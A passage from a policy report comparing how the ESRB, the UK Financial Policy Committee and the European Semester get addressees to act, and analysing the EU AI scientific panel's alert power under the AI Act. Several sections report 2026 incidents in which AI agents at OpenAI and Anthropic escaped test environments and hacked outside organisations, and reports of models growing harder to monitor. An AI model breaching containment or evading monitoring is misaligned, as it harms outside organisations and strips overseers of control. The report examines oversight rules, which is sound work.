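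The annex should go to as few people as possible. The server's maker needs the details of the flaw but not the wording that defeats the AI model's safeguards, and the AI company needs both. Authorities could use a secure channel like the one the ESRB joined in January 2025, which EU financial authorities have for exchanging confidential information during large cyber incidents.

Experts who want to stay on good terms with a company may be tempted to move an embarrassing finding to the confidential annex and call it sensitive. They should therefore have to record, for each item in the annex, how an attacker could use it or which trade secret it would reveal. Because the notice discloses that the annex exists, outsiders can at least ask about it, which nobody could do about the ESRB's 2011 letters until 2013.

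Secrecy should also have an end date. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and an annex could follow the same rule unless the experts give a reason to keep it confidential longer. Instructions for making a pathogen are an exception because no software update will make them harmless. They should stay confidential permanently, and most recipients of the annex should not get them.

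## Duties to reply in the United Kingdom and the European Semester

Every ESRB recommendation carries a duty to act or explain and comes from a board that includes some of the addressees and has no power to give orders. The ESRB's record alone therefore can't show which of these features matters most. Two other regimes combine them differently. In the United Kingdom, a committee of the Bank of England sends recommendations to financial regulators and can turn some of its requests into orders. In the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies, governments receive recommendations on anything from pensions to building permits.

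British regulators turned a 2014 recommendation on large mortgages into a binding rule in just over three months. Within a year, EU governments had made at least "some progress" on only half of the recommendations they received in 2025.

### The Financial Policy Committee's powers

In 2012, the UK Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) by amending the *Bank of England Act 1998*. The committee looks for systemic risks to the British financial system and tries to reduce them, mainly through two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate body, regulates how financial firms treat their customers.

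The FPC can make recommendations to either regulator. If the committee states that the duty to "comply or explain" applies, the regulator must follow the recommendation as soon as reasonably practicable, or tell the committee to what extent it has not done so and why. The committee can also make recommendations to the Treasury or anyone else, who have no legal duty to reply.

For some measures, the FPC can also give a regulator a binding direction. The Treasury chooses these measures, normally with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. A direction can't single out a named firm, require a regulator to exceed its legal powers, or set the method or deadline. The committee has used this power for the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital relative to its total assets, regardless of their risk. It sets one tool itself, the countercyclical capital buffer.

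The publicity rules are nearly the opposite of the ESRB's. The Bank must publish a record of each FPC meeting within six weeks, including any recommendations and any refusal by a regulator to follow one. The committee can withhold information if publishing it would be against the public interest, but it must then set an earliest publication date or keep the question under review. It must also review each direction every year and consider whether to revoke it.

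The FPC must also answer recommendations about its own objective, which the Treasury sends at least once a year. The committee has to reply in writing with what it has done, what it intends to do, or why it disagrees, and the Treasury publishes both letters. In 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, wrote on 26 November, and the Bank's governor sent the committee's response 23 days later (Bailey, 2025).

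### The 2014 limit on large mortgages

By 2014 British house prices were recovering, and a growing share of new mortgages were very large relative to the borrower's income. In June the FPC recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's pre-tax income should make up no more than 15% of any lender's new mortgages. A bank that makes 10,000 mortgages in a quarter could make 1,500 such loans. For a couple who earn £60,000 a year, the threshold is £270,000. They might still get a mortgage above that amount, so the measure is gentler than a cap on every loan.

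The PRA consulted on draft rules the same month, and the final rules took effect on 1 October (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Implementing the Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios*, 2014). The FPC had wanted to exempt lenders with less than £100 million of new mortgages a year. After small specialist lenders objected, the PRA also exempted lenders that made fewer than 300 loans. It let banks in the same group share their allowances, but it did not let lenders save unused allowance for a later quarter.

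The limit was easy to accept because it required little at first. The FPC described it as insurance against a stronger housing boom and did not intend it to restrict lending immediately. Large mortgages are still well below the limit overall. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), lenders covered by the limit make about 850,000 new mortgages a year on average, of which about 76,000, or 9%, are large. A 15% share would be 127,500.

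Later changes took longer, even though they relaxed the rules. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Proposed amendments to PRA Rulebook and FCA Guidance* (2025), the FPC recommended raising the threshold for small lenders to £150 million in November 2024. The regulators finished this fairly trivial change about eight months later, in July 2025.

By then the FPC had asked for a bigger revision. In June 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the market as a whole did not. Suppose one bank makes 6,000 mortgages and another makes 4,000. Under the old rule, the first could make up to 900 large loans and the second up to 600. If the second bank wants to make only 200, the total can't exceed 1,100, or 11% of the market. Under the new approach, the first bank could make 1,300, almost 22% of its own lending, and the total would still be 15% of the market.

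The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 June 2025* (2025) gives the reasons. The government wanted to make home ownership more accessible, and the committee saw supporting this as part of its role. It acknowledged that buyers' main obstacle was saving a deposit, and that a limit based on income has little effect on this. But while some lenders had no interest in large loans, the limit held back others, and most lenders stayed well below it for fear of breaching it by accident.

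The timing carried some risk because the FCA had recently clarified its rule on testing whether borrowers could afford higher interest rates. Major lenders had responded by lowering the rates they used in many of these tests by about 1.1 percentage points. The FPC expected future borrowers to be less able to cope with rising rates but considered the risk contained, partly because of the 15% limit, which it was about to loosen for individual lenders.

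The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) offered lenders a temporary exemption from the old rule while it reviewed the requirements, so they did not have to wait for the new one. The PRA has a legal duty to consult when it changes its rules, and it published its proposals only on 1 April 2026, nine months after the recommendation (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). The regulators have since adopted the change and will calculate the share of large loans across the market every quarter, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026). If that share rises above 15%, they will have to decide which lenders should cut back, which they did not have to do when each lender had its own limit.

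### Why British regulators complied

The duty to explain is probably not the main reason. It applies only if the FPC invokes it, and the FPC did not do so in the wording of the 2014 recommendation that the PRA quoted, or in the published text of the 2025 one, so the duty may not have applied to either. Governments that receive ESRB recommendations must explain themselves, and several still refused to act or took years to do so.

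Overlapping membership is a better candidate. The FPC had 12 voting members at its June 2025 meeting. Six were Bank of England executives, including the head of the PRA, one was the head of the FCA, and five were outside experts appointed by the chancellor. The people who would have to carry out the recommendation therefore helped to write it. Two of the outside experts stayed out of the committee's discussion of stablecoins that day because of their links to companies in related businesses, but the heads of the regulators take part in decisions about their own agencies.

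This arrangement can produce quick compliance in two ways. The regulators may be easier to persuade because they have heard the arguments and had a say. Or the committee may avoid recommending anything they would resist, in which case its good record is partly due to those omissions. The published records don't show which effect is larger.

The effect of binding powers is harder to judge. The FPC could only recommend the mortgage limit in June 2014, because the Treasury did not give it the power to order such limits until April 2015. But about two weeks before the recommendation, the chancellor, George Osborne, had announced that he would give the committee powers over mortgages, so a regulator that refused could have expected an order within a year or so.

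Four cases with different combinations of these features help a little.

| Case | Duty to explain | Addressee has a vote | Binding power behind the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPC on large mortgages, 2014 | Apparently not invoked | Yes | Not yet, but promised | Rule in force in just over three months |
| FPC on the remit of the Pensions Regulator, 2023 | No | No | No | Still outstanding after 27 months |
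| ESRB to the European Commission on stablecoins, 2025 | Yes | Yes, one of 37 | No | Main request not adopted |
| ESRB to the Netherlands on its loan-to-value limit, 2019 | Yes | Not the finance ministry | No | Refused |

The second case began in March 2023, when the FPC recommended that Britain's Pensions Regulator should have to consider financial stability. Parliament sets this regulator's objectives, so neither the PRA nor the FCA could make the change. Here the FPC is much like the ESRB, because it can make a public request but must then wait for politicians to act.

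The stablecoin case suggests that a vote and a duty to explain are not enough to secure compliance. But it is an imperfect test of the effect of membership, because one vote among 37 gives the Commission much less influence over a recommendation than the British regulators have over the FPC's. The FPC also tends to cooperate with the PRA even where it could give orders. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) announces a joint consultation by the FPC and PRA on changes to the leverage ratio rules, which the FPC had imposed partly by direction.

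### Yearly recommendations to EU governments

The European Semester began in 2011, the same year as the ESRB. Each spring the European Commission examines every member state's economy and proposes country-specific recommendations, which national ministers in the Council then adopt. In 2026 the Commission published its proposals on 3 June, and the Council adopted the recommendations on 10 July, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts country-specific recommendations* (2026). The Council must itself explain any departure from the Commission's proposals, as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) notes.

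Governments report on their progress the following April. For example, the Council recommended in July 2025 that Ireland strengthen its defence spending and readiness. The Irish government sent its progress report in April 2026 (RTÉ, 2026), and the Commission published its assessment in June. Hungary had not sent its report by then.

The European Commission grades progress on a five-level scale. The shares in the table are for the recommendations adopted in 2025 and come from the Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), except the 7%, which is 100% minus the other shares.

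| Grade | Rough meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full implementation | The government has carried out everything needed | 3% |
| Substantial progress | It has adopted measures that go most of the way and carried out most of them | 7% |
| Some progress | It has adopted measures, but they solve only part of the problem or much work remains | 40% |
| Limited progress | It has announced measures, or adopted ones that help only a little | 42% |
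| No progress | It has neither adopted nor credibly announced any measures | 8% |

The Commission's description of this as "good progress" is generous, because governments had largely or fully dealt with only a tenth of the recommendations. Financial services and financial stability were among the areas with less progress.

Earlier studies also found weak implementation. Zsolt Darvas and Álvaro Leandro of Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, found in 2015 that implementation had been modest when the Semester began and had since declined. Governments followed the Semester's recommendations about as often as advice from the OECD, an international economic organisation that has no power over them. The European Court of Auditors' *European Semester* (2020) reported that governments had fully or substantially addressed only about a quarter of the recommendations made between 2011 and 2018, and had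 made limited or no progress on almost a third.

The Commission described much the same record more favorably. By early 2020, governments had made at least some progress on about two-thirds of all recommendations since 2011, according to EU Monitor's *Winter Package puts competitive sustainability at the heart of the European Semester*. Governments had had several years to act on many of these recommendations, but less than one year to act on those from July 2025, so the fall from two-thirds to a half does not show that implementation has worsened.

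The Semester's figures also look much worse than the ESRB's, partly because the two grade inaction differently. The Semester has no grade for sufficiently explained inaction, so a government that does nothing for an excellent reason is still graded as making no progress. In the ESRB's assessment of foreign-currency lending, 86 of the 196 national grades were for inaction that the assessors accepted. If only action had counted, at most 110 of the 196 grades, or 56%, could have been good. That is close to the Semester's 50%, although many of the inactive countries had almost no foreign-currency lending to limit.

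The EU also has stronger powers to enforce part of the Semester. It can open a formal procedure against a country whose budget deficit is too large, and it can eventually fine countries that use the euro, though it has never fined one for an excessive deficit. In June 2026 the Commission found that Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Bulgaria and Croatia had exceeded their recommended spending growth by a wide margin in 2025, but it considered opening a procedure only against Bulgaria. This restraint was partly justified, because Luxembourg and the Netherlands had deficits and debts within the EU's limits. Even so, a finance minister could reasonably conclude that the risk of a fine is small.

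### Recovery money and what happened to compliance

The European Court of Auditors' *The European Semester* recommended a stronger link between EU funds and the recommendations. The EU created one in 2021 with the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a large fund to help countries recover from the COVID-19 pandemic. To get the money, each government wrote a plan that addressed all or a significant part of its country-specific recommendations. The plan set milestones and targets for its reforms and investments, and the Commission paid in instalments as the government met them.

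Before this change, a government that dropped an unpopular reform received a poor grade in a long document that few voters read. Now its finance ministry could lose part of a payment it was counting on. The Commission credits the facility with reforms of pensions, courts, taxes and building permits in many countries, but it designed the facility and so has an interest in judging it a success.

The yearly grades don't show a large improvement. Governments made at least some progress on half of the 2025 recommendations while the facility was still paying out, about the same as in the previous year's assessment. The grades may understate the facility's effect. The Commission drew up the 2025 recommendations after reviewing what remained from the years since 2019, so governments had probably already dealt with some of the easier requests. But governments also chose which reforms to put in their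 plans, and had good reason to choose ones they could deliver.

It is too early to know whether any improvement will last. Governments had until 31 August 2026 to meet their final milestones, so the latest assessment, published in June, still counted reforms linked to payments. The first assessment after the deadline is due in spring 2027, but it will be an imperfect test because governments may keep complying in the hope of money from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission wants to link that budget to the Semester in a similar way. Under its proposal, national spending plans should address all or a significant part of the challenges identified in the Semester, according to *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Autumn Package*. The European Parliament's *Report on European Semester for economic policy coordination 2026* (2026) expects the 2026 recommendations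 to play an essential role in these plans.

The EU made a similar bargain with eight countries, giving them seven years instead of four to bring their budgets into line in return for promised reforms and investments. In June 2026 the Commission found that all eight had kept their promises satisfactorily overall, even though Belgium's parliament had not yet adopted a pension reform due in 2025 and France had suspended its 2023 pension reform until January 2028. Such deals can weaken over time because the assessor may become more reluctant to give a bad grade when it would have serious consequences.

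### The three regimes compared

| | ESRB recommendation | FPC recommendation to the PRA or FCA | European Semester recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Governments, central banks, supervisors and EU bodies | Two national regulators | National governments |
| Deadline | Dates set in each recommendation | As soon as reasonably practicable, if the duty to comply or explain applies | Progress report every April |
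| Who judges the reply | Staff from other member institutions, then the General Board | The FPC, without formal grades | The Commission, on a five-level scale |
| Publicity | Confidential unless two-thirds of votes cast favour publication | Normally published within six weeks, including refusals | Recommendations and assessments are public |
| Power in reserve | None | Binding directions on measures the Treasury has listed | Deficit and imbalance procedures; EU money from 2021 to 2026 |

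Publicity can't explain much of the difference between these records, because the Semester is at least as open as the British system and governments still leave many of its recommendations largely unimplemented.

Who has to respond probably explains more. The PRA could write the mortgage rule itself, and its head does not have to win an election. A government that receives a Semester recommendation on pensions may need a parliamentary majority for a reform that voters hate. The ESRB's housing recommendations fall in between, since supervisors could take some measures alone and others needed a minister or a new law. The difficulty of the measure also matters. The 2014 mortgage limit restricted few lenders at first, whereas the ESRB asked the Netherlands for a limit that would have immediately required many buyers to save more.

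Money probably makes governments more likely to adopt reforms, at least while they still have a payment to lose. The Semester's grades are too coarse to show how much more likely, because they record only whether a government adopted a reform, not whether it would have done so without the money.

In Britain, it isn't possible to separate the effect of regulators' membership of the FPC from the effect of its binding power over them, because the same law established both for the same two regulators. The PRA also has other ties to the committee, since it is part of the Bank and shares its governor. The most useful evidence would be a case in which the PRA publicly refused a recommendation that the FPC had the power to impose. If the PRA then gave way only after a direction, the binding power would clearly have mattered. Such a case may never arise if the committee's members settle their disagreements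 before they vote.

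## The alert power of the EU's AI scientific panel

The EU's AI scientific panel cannot issue orders, but it can send qualified alerts about AI models to the AI Office, which has that power. The Office then has two weeks to start using its powers or close the alert, and it does not have to explain a decision to close.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any alerts, so outsiders can judge the power only from the legal texts and the panel's first six months.

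### Two grounds for an alert

The panel's power to send alerts comes from Article 90 of the AI Act. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and it needs to be, because the panel could rarely prove that a model is dangerous without the company's own test results. The requirement that the risk be "concrete identifiable" is more demanding. A general fear that AI is becoming too capable would probably not qualify, but evidence that a particular model helps beginners break into hospital networks in several countries would. An AI equivalent of the ESRB's 2022 general warning, which covered the whole financial system, would have to take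 a form other than an alert.

An alert must contain the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company that provides the model. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. It can also suggest a remedy, but doesn't have to.

### Models below the computing threshold

The second ground matters mainly for models that the computing threshold misses. A model enters the systemic-risk class under Article 51 if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission bases that decision on criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*,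 2026). The annex also covers test results and how autonomously the model can work.

Suppose a small company trains a model partly on the output of a much larger one, using 4 × 10^24 operations. That is 40% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Outside researchers then find that the model is about as good at breaking into computers as some models in the class. The panel could alert the AI Office, and the Commission could designate the model under Article 52. The company would then take on the extra duties of the class, including protecting the model from theft. It could ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months.

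The Commission can also designate a model without an alert, so the panel's alert is most useful when the AI Office has overlooked a model or is reluctant to deal with it.

Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, which is the more obvious case. This is probably a drafting mistake in the cross-reference, and it should make little difference because the Commission can designate models on its own initiative.

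Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify and postpone rules for other kinds of AI. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, did not change the provisions on alerts, designation or the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### What the Commission can do after an alert

The Commission's main powers over the companies are in Articles 91 to 93.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
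|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to check compliance, or the panel needs them for its work |
| 92 | Test the model, if necessary with access to its source code | The company's information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating an EU-wide risk from a model in the systemic-risk class |
| 93 | Require the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary; an order to reduce a risk also requires serious concerns based on testing |

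The Act calls these demands "requests", but if a company refuses one, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission must still meet the conditions after an alert. In the example above, the small company's model is outside the class, so the Commission could not immediately test it for systemic risk. It would normally have to request information and designate the model first.

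Article 90 also does not oblige the Commission to do any of this. After an alert, the Commission "may exercise" its powers. The Act's preamble is worded more firmly. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a preamble can only help to interpret a law and creates no duties, so the "may" in Article 90 carries more legal weight.

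### Thirty-one votes and two weeks

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without the AI Office's permission. To send it, they need a majority of all members, currently 31 of 60.

An alert needs votes from 31 of the panel's 60 members, so a member who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes against. Those 31 votes are 52% of the total if all 60 members vote, but 69% if only 45 do, which is more than the two-thirds share the ESRB needs for a recommendation. The panel's rules of procedure could make this threshold easier to reach with a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. Whether members can use it for alerts depends on how the panel writes those rules.

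The Commission justified requiring a majority by pointing to the possible consequences for the company. This is a fair concern, since news of an alert could drive away customers. But the panel is only asking the AI Office to look into something, and it sends the alert through a secure online channel, where it can also correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. Two weeks is short even compared with the 72 days the Commission had to report on stablecoins.

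However, the AI Office can apparently postpone the deadline by asking for more information. The deadline runs from the day the office has a complete alert, and a request for information makes the alert incomplete until the panel answers. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the office asks a question on 12 March, and the panel answers on 22 March, the office seems to have until 5 April. The Implementing Regulation does not limit the number of questions or set a penalty for missing the deadline.

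A single request for information also counts as using the powers. The AI Office could meet its duty by writing to the company on the fourteenth day, and it has no deadline for what it does afterwards. This is probably sensible, because two weeks is enough time to ask a company good questions but rarely enough to establish whether its model is dangerous.

The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before launching any measure. A rapporteur, who leads the expert work, and two contributors help the Office.

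### No reasons for closing an alert

The silence about reasons stands out because the AI Office must explain itself when it turns down three similar requests.

| Request to the AI Office | Who makes it | Time limit | Reasons for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information from a company for the panel's work | The panel | Two weeks | Required |
| Provide the panel's support to a national authority | National authority | Two weeks | Required |
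| Investigate certain AI systems | National authority | Four months | Required |
| Act on a qualified alert | The panel | Two weeks | Not required |

The first two duties are in the same Implementing Regulation as the alert procedure. The July 2026 amendments added the third. It applies, for example, when a national authority has good reason to suspect that a chatbot breaks the Act, if the chatbot's maker also built the underlying model. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the authority's request and either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. This duty is very like act or explain, but it covers only requests from national authorities.

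The AI Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's information requests and what it decided about them. It does not have to report alerts it closes, so member states might never learn that the panel raised them.

The AI Office could privately tell the experts why it is closing an alert, even if the reasons could reveal trade secrets or the plan of an investigation, because the experts have signed confidentiality declarations. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. But writing down the reasons should not take long, even for a busy office, because an office that has properly evaluated an alert already knows why it is closing it.

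### Access to evidence

The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a company if a third of its members, or 20 of 60, support the request. Members can therefore agree to investigate more easily than they can agree to send an alert. The panel must show that it can't do its work without the information, and the AI Office weighs that need against the company's interest in keeping trade secrets.

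Only a rapporteur can make the request, however, and the panel does not appoint its own rapporteurs. The Implementing Regulation is inconsistent about whether the Commission or the panel's secretariat appoints them. It also does not guarantee a rapporteur to members who start an alert on their own initiative, so those members might be unable to ask for the information they need, even if 20 colleagues support them.

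If the AI Office obtains the information, only the rapporteur and contributors may see it. If they number three, the other 57 panel members would have to vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it could make cautious experts less willing to vote for an alert.

Members can also gather evidence at a hearing with outsiders. The chair may ask the secretariat to organise one if at least three members want it. The list of participants and the hearing's conclusions must be public, so a hearing could draw attention to a problem before the panel votes on an alert.

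### Pay and independence

The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office requests. Experts who start an alert themselves can claim travel expenses but no fee. Most have other jobs, so they would probably have to work on such an alert in the evenings and at weekends. A determined expert would still do it, but the payment rules favour the AI Office's priorities over the panel's own.

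The rules are stricter about independence from AI companies. An expert may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Experts must also publicly declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family members. The rules are less clear when an expert's employer tests models for a provider, because the contract is then with the employer.

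The panel is less independent of the office it is supposed to alert. The Commission appoints the members for renewable two-year terms and chooses the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation. Unlike some of the ESRB's addressees, the AI Office has no vote on the alerts it receives, but it provides the panel's secretariat together with the Commission's research centre, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Experts do have some protection, because the grounds for dismissing them concern breaches of the rules, not unwelcome opinions.

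### Whether an alert would become public

Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation requires the secretariat to publish "opinions or recommendations" that the panel produces in its tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act, unless publication would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. Sending alerts is one of those tasks, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as either an opinion or a recommendation.

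The wording elsewhere doesn't settle the question. The Implementing Regulation refers in one place to alerts "or other tasks" of the panel, as if alerts were ordinary tasks, but in another it lists Article 90 separately from the tasks under Article 68(3). The experts could not publish a full alert themselves if it contained confidential information. In practice, the secretariat may have to decide whether to publish, which would give the AI Office a say in whether the public learns about an alert that the Office has closed.

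### The panel's first six months

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The appointments came more than eight months after applications closed and filled all 60 places. Based on the nationalities the Commission lists, 49 members come from the EU or the three other countries that count towards the required four-fifths, one more than the minimum. Most members work in academia. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

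The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that helps improve AI. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies.

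The panel then contributed to the AI Office's questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

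The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment. The AI Office briefed the experts on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work. The experts also discussed what to work on first in areas such as testing, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Enforcement had not gone far either. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. In November, three civil society groups and their supporters had urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission followed its questions with tests and, if necessary, fines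 or removal from the market.

The law may limit what the Commission can do. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. The panel can help establish what happened, but an alert would not settle this legal dispute.

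There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert about these incidents or anything else. The Commission's account of the November meeting doesn't mention one. A confidential alert is possible but seems unlikely in this case, because the AI Office was already investigating and had let the experts help with its questions, so they influenced the inquiry without needing the 31 votes an alert requires.

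This informal cooperation is a little like Britain's, where regulators help write the recommendations they receive. It works well as long as the AI Office wants the experts' help, but nobody yet knows what would happen if the panel wanted an investigation and the office did not.

An alert might have sped up the Commission's response. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, but the Commission did not send its requests until October. If the panel had sent a complete alert in mid-August, the AI Office would have had to decide by the end of that month whether to act. But the panel was then less than three months old, and it may not have been organised enough to vote on an alert.

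### An alert beside an ESRB recommendation

| | ESRB recommendation | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board made up mostly of central bankers | Independent experts |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of the votes cast | A majority of all members |
| Subject | A risk to the financial system | One AI model |
| Content | Remedies and a timeline | Facts and reasons; a remedy is optional |
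| Addressee | Governments, supervisors or EU bodies | The AI Office |
| Who else must know | The European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and three EU agencies | The AI Board, but only if the AI Office acts |
| Time to respond | Set in each recommendation, often a year or more | Two weeks to start a measure or close the alert |
| Duty to explain inaction | Yes | No |
| Who checks the response | ESRB assessors, who grade it | Nobody |
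| Publication | If two-thirds of the votes cast favour it | Unclear |
| Addressee's powers | Vary; some addressees need a new law | Can demand information, test models and restrict their sale |

An alert is closer to an ESRB warning than to a recommendation in terms of the duty to reply. But a minister can ignore a warning, while the AI Office must at least evaluate an alert and decide what to do with it.

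The AI Office is also better placed to act than many of the ESRB's addressees because it can question a company without a new law. In this respect it is more like Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which could write the 2014 mortgage rule itself.

The Commission's record is less encouraging. The ESRB gave it one of its lowest grades for its response to the recommendation on money market funds, and the Commission has not adopted the main request on stablecoins. Those recommendations concerned the content of EU law, and changing the law is harder than sending a company a list of questions. Still, the Commission fell short of the ESRB's requests even when it had a duty to explain itself, and it has no such duty when its AI Office closes an alert.

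Outsiders would also find it harder to apply pressure, because members of the European Parliament cannot ask about an alert they have never heard of. Dutch members of parliament had read the ESRB's housing warning, so they could question their finance minister about it. The panel can try again with better evidence after the AI Office closes an alert, but the experts will have to guess what was missing unless the office chooses to explain its decision.

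## Who should receive an expert alert about an AI model and what should follow

The AI Office is the best body to receive the scientific panel's alerts, because it has more power over AI models than any other EU authority. But it should have to publish its reasons when it closes an alert, and other authorities should get a copy of each alert so that the Office can't ignore one unnoticed. The ESRB's record gives some support for such a duty, but much less for stronger automatic consequences, such as taking a model off the market as soon as experts raise a concern.

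### From mortgages to AI models

The argument for treating an AI alert like an ESRB recommendation is that experts notice some risks before the rules cover them, the authorities that could act are tempted to wait, and a duty to give reasons makes it harder for them to wait. All three points apply to AI models as much as to mortgages.

Experts noticed that AI models were becoming dangerously good at hacking, but not long in advance. In December 2025 the ESRB's scientific advisers called for a "thoughtful and measured policy approach" to AI in finance (ESRB, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, 2025). Models released around that time could complete, on average, 34% of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human about 20 hours. By mid-2026 the latest models could complete all of it (ESRB, *Addressing frontier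 AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026). The board raised its rating of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

Outside experts can react faster than lawmakers, but they may have only a few months' lead. The company's own staff are often the first to know about a new danger, because they test the model before anyone else can use it.

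The second step is less certain for AI. A finance minister puts off mortgage limits because they annoy voters. The AI Office doesn't answer to voters, but its staff is limited, companies can take it to court, and the American government opposes international AI rules. It also has a reason to act, because the Commission wants its new law to look effective.

The events of 2026 fit either view. On 31 July, in response to the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, senior Commission officials said publicly that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The AI Office could enforce the rules from 2 August but did not send its questions until October. It had first read documents that the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's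 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Reading the voluntary documents before sending questions was sensible, although two months is a long time for that step.

The Commission was also slow to set up the panel. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But it did not appoint the members until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

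The third step is the weakest. The Dutch government gave a poor explanation for its high loan-to-value limit and kept the limit anyway, while the ESRB excused Germany from setting limits partly because German data were poor. A duty to give reasons embarrasses an authority that has none but puts very little pressure on one with a passable excuse. Whether the duty would work for AI therefore depends on how often the AI Office would have a passable excuse for not acting.

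### How an AI alert differs from a housing warning

The AI Office has fewer grounds for inaction than a finance ministry, because it already has binding powers and can question a company immediately. It can cite a lack of power only in particular cases, such as an incident that may fall under the Act's research exemption. A duty to explain would be more useful for AI than it was for housing, because it would show whether a regulator uses the powers it has.

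An alert also names a company. A country can survive a mistaken housing warning, but a small AI company might lose most of its customers over a mistaken alert, which is a good reason to hear from the company before publishing anything. But an alert about one model is easier to check than a housing warning. Economists can argue for years about whether Danish homes are overpriced, while testers with access to a model can often find out within days whether it can break into a certain kind of server.

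Speed is a bigger problem. Housing risks build up over years, and even the fastest country took more than two years to introduce binding mortgage limits. In July 2026 the ESRB cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of models with advanced cyber abilities. By early November, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) already discussed Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A compliance report that arrived after 13 months, like the one on money market funds, would cover a model that hardly anyone still used.

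Companies replace models quickly, so a company can also excuse inaction by saying that it no longer sells the model named in the alert. An alert should therefore apply to the company's later models unless the company shows that they lack the dangerous ability.

Finally, the panel's members are independent experts, whereas many ESRB board members lead institutions that receive its recommendations. The experts can therefore criticise the AI Office without criticising their own employer. But they lack the influence that comes from having the addressee as a member, which probably helped the Bank of England's committee get its 2014 mortgage limit adopted so quickly.

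### The ESRB's own warning about AI

The ESRB's June 2026 warning about AI and cyberattacks is a useful case for deciding who should receive an expert alert. The ESRB asked financial supervisors to make sure payment systems are well protected and banks' boards take the threat seriously. It mentioned the AI Act's stricter rules for the most capable models but made no specific request to the AI Office.

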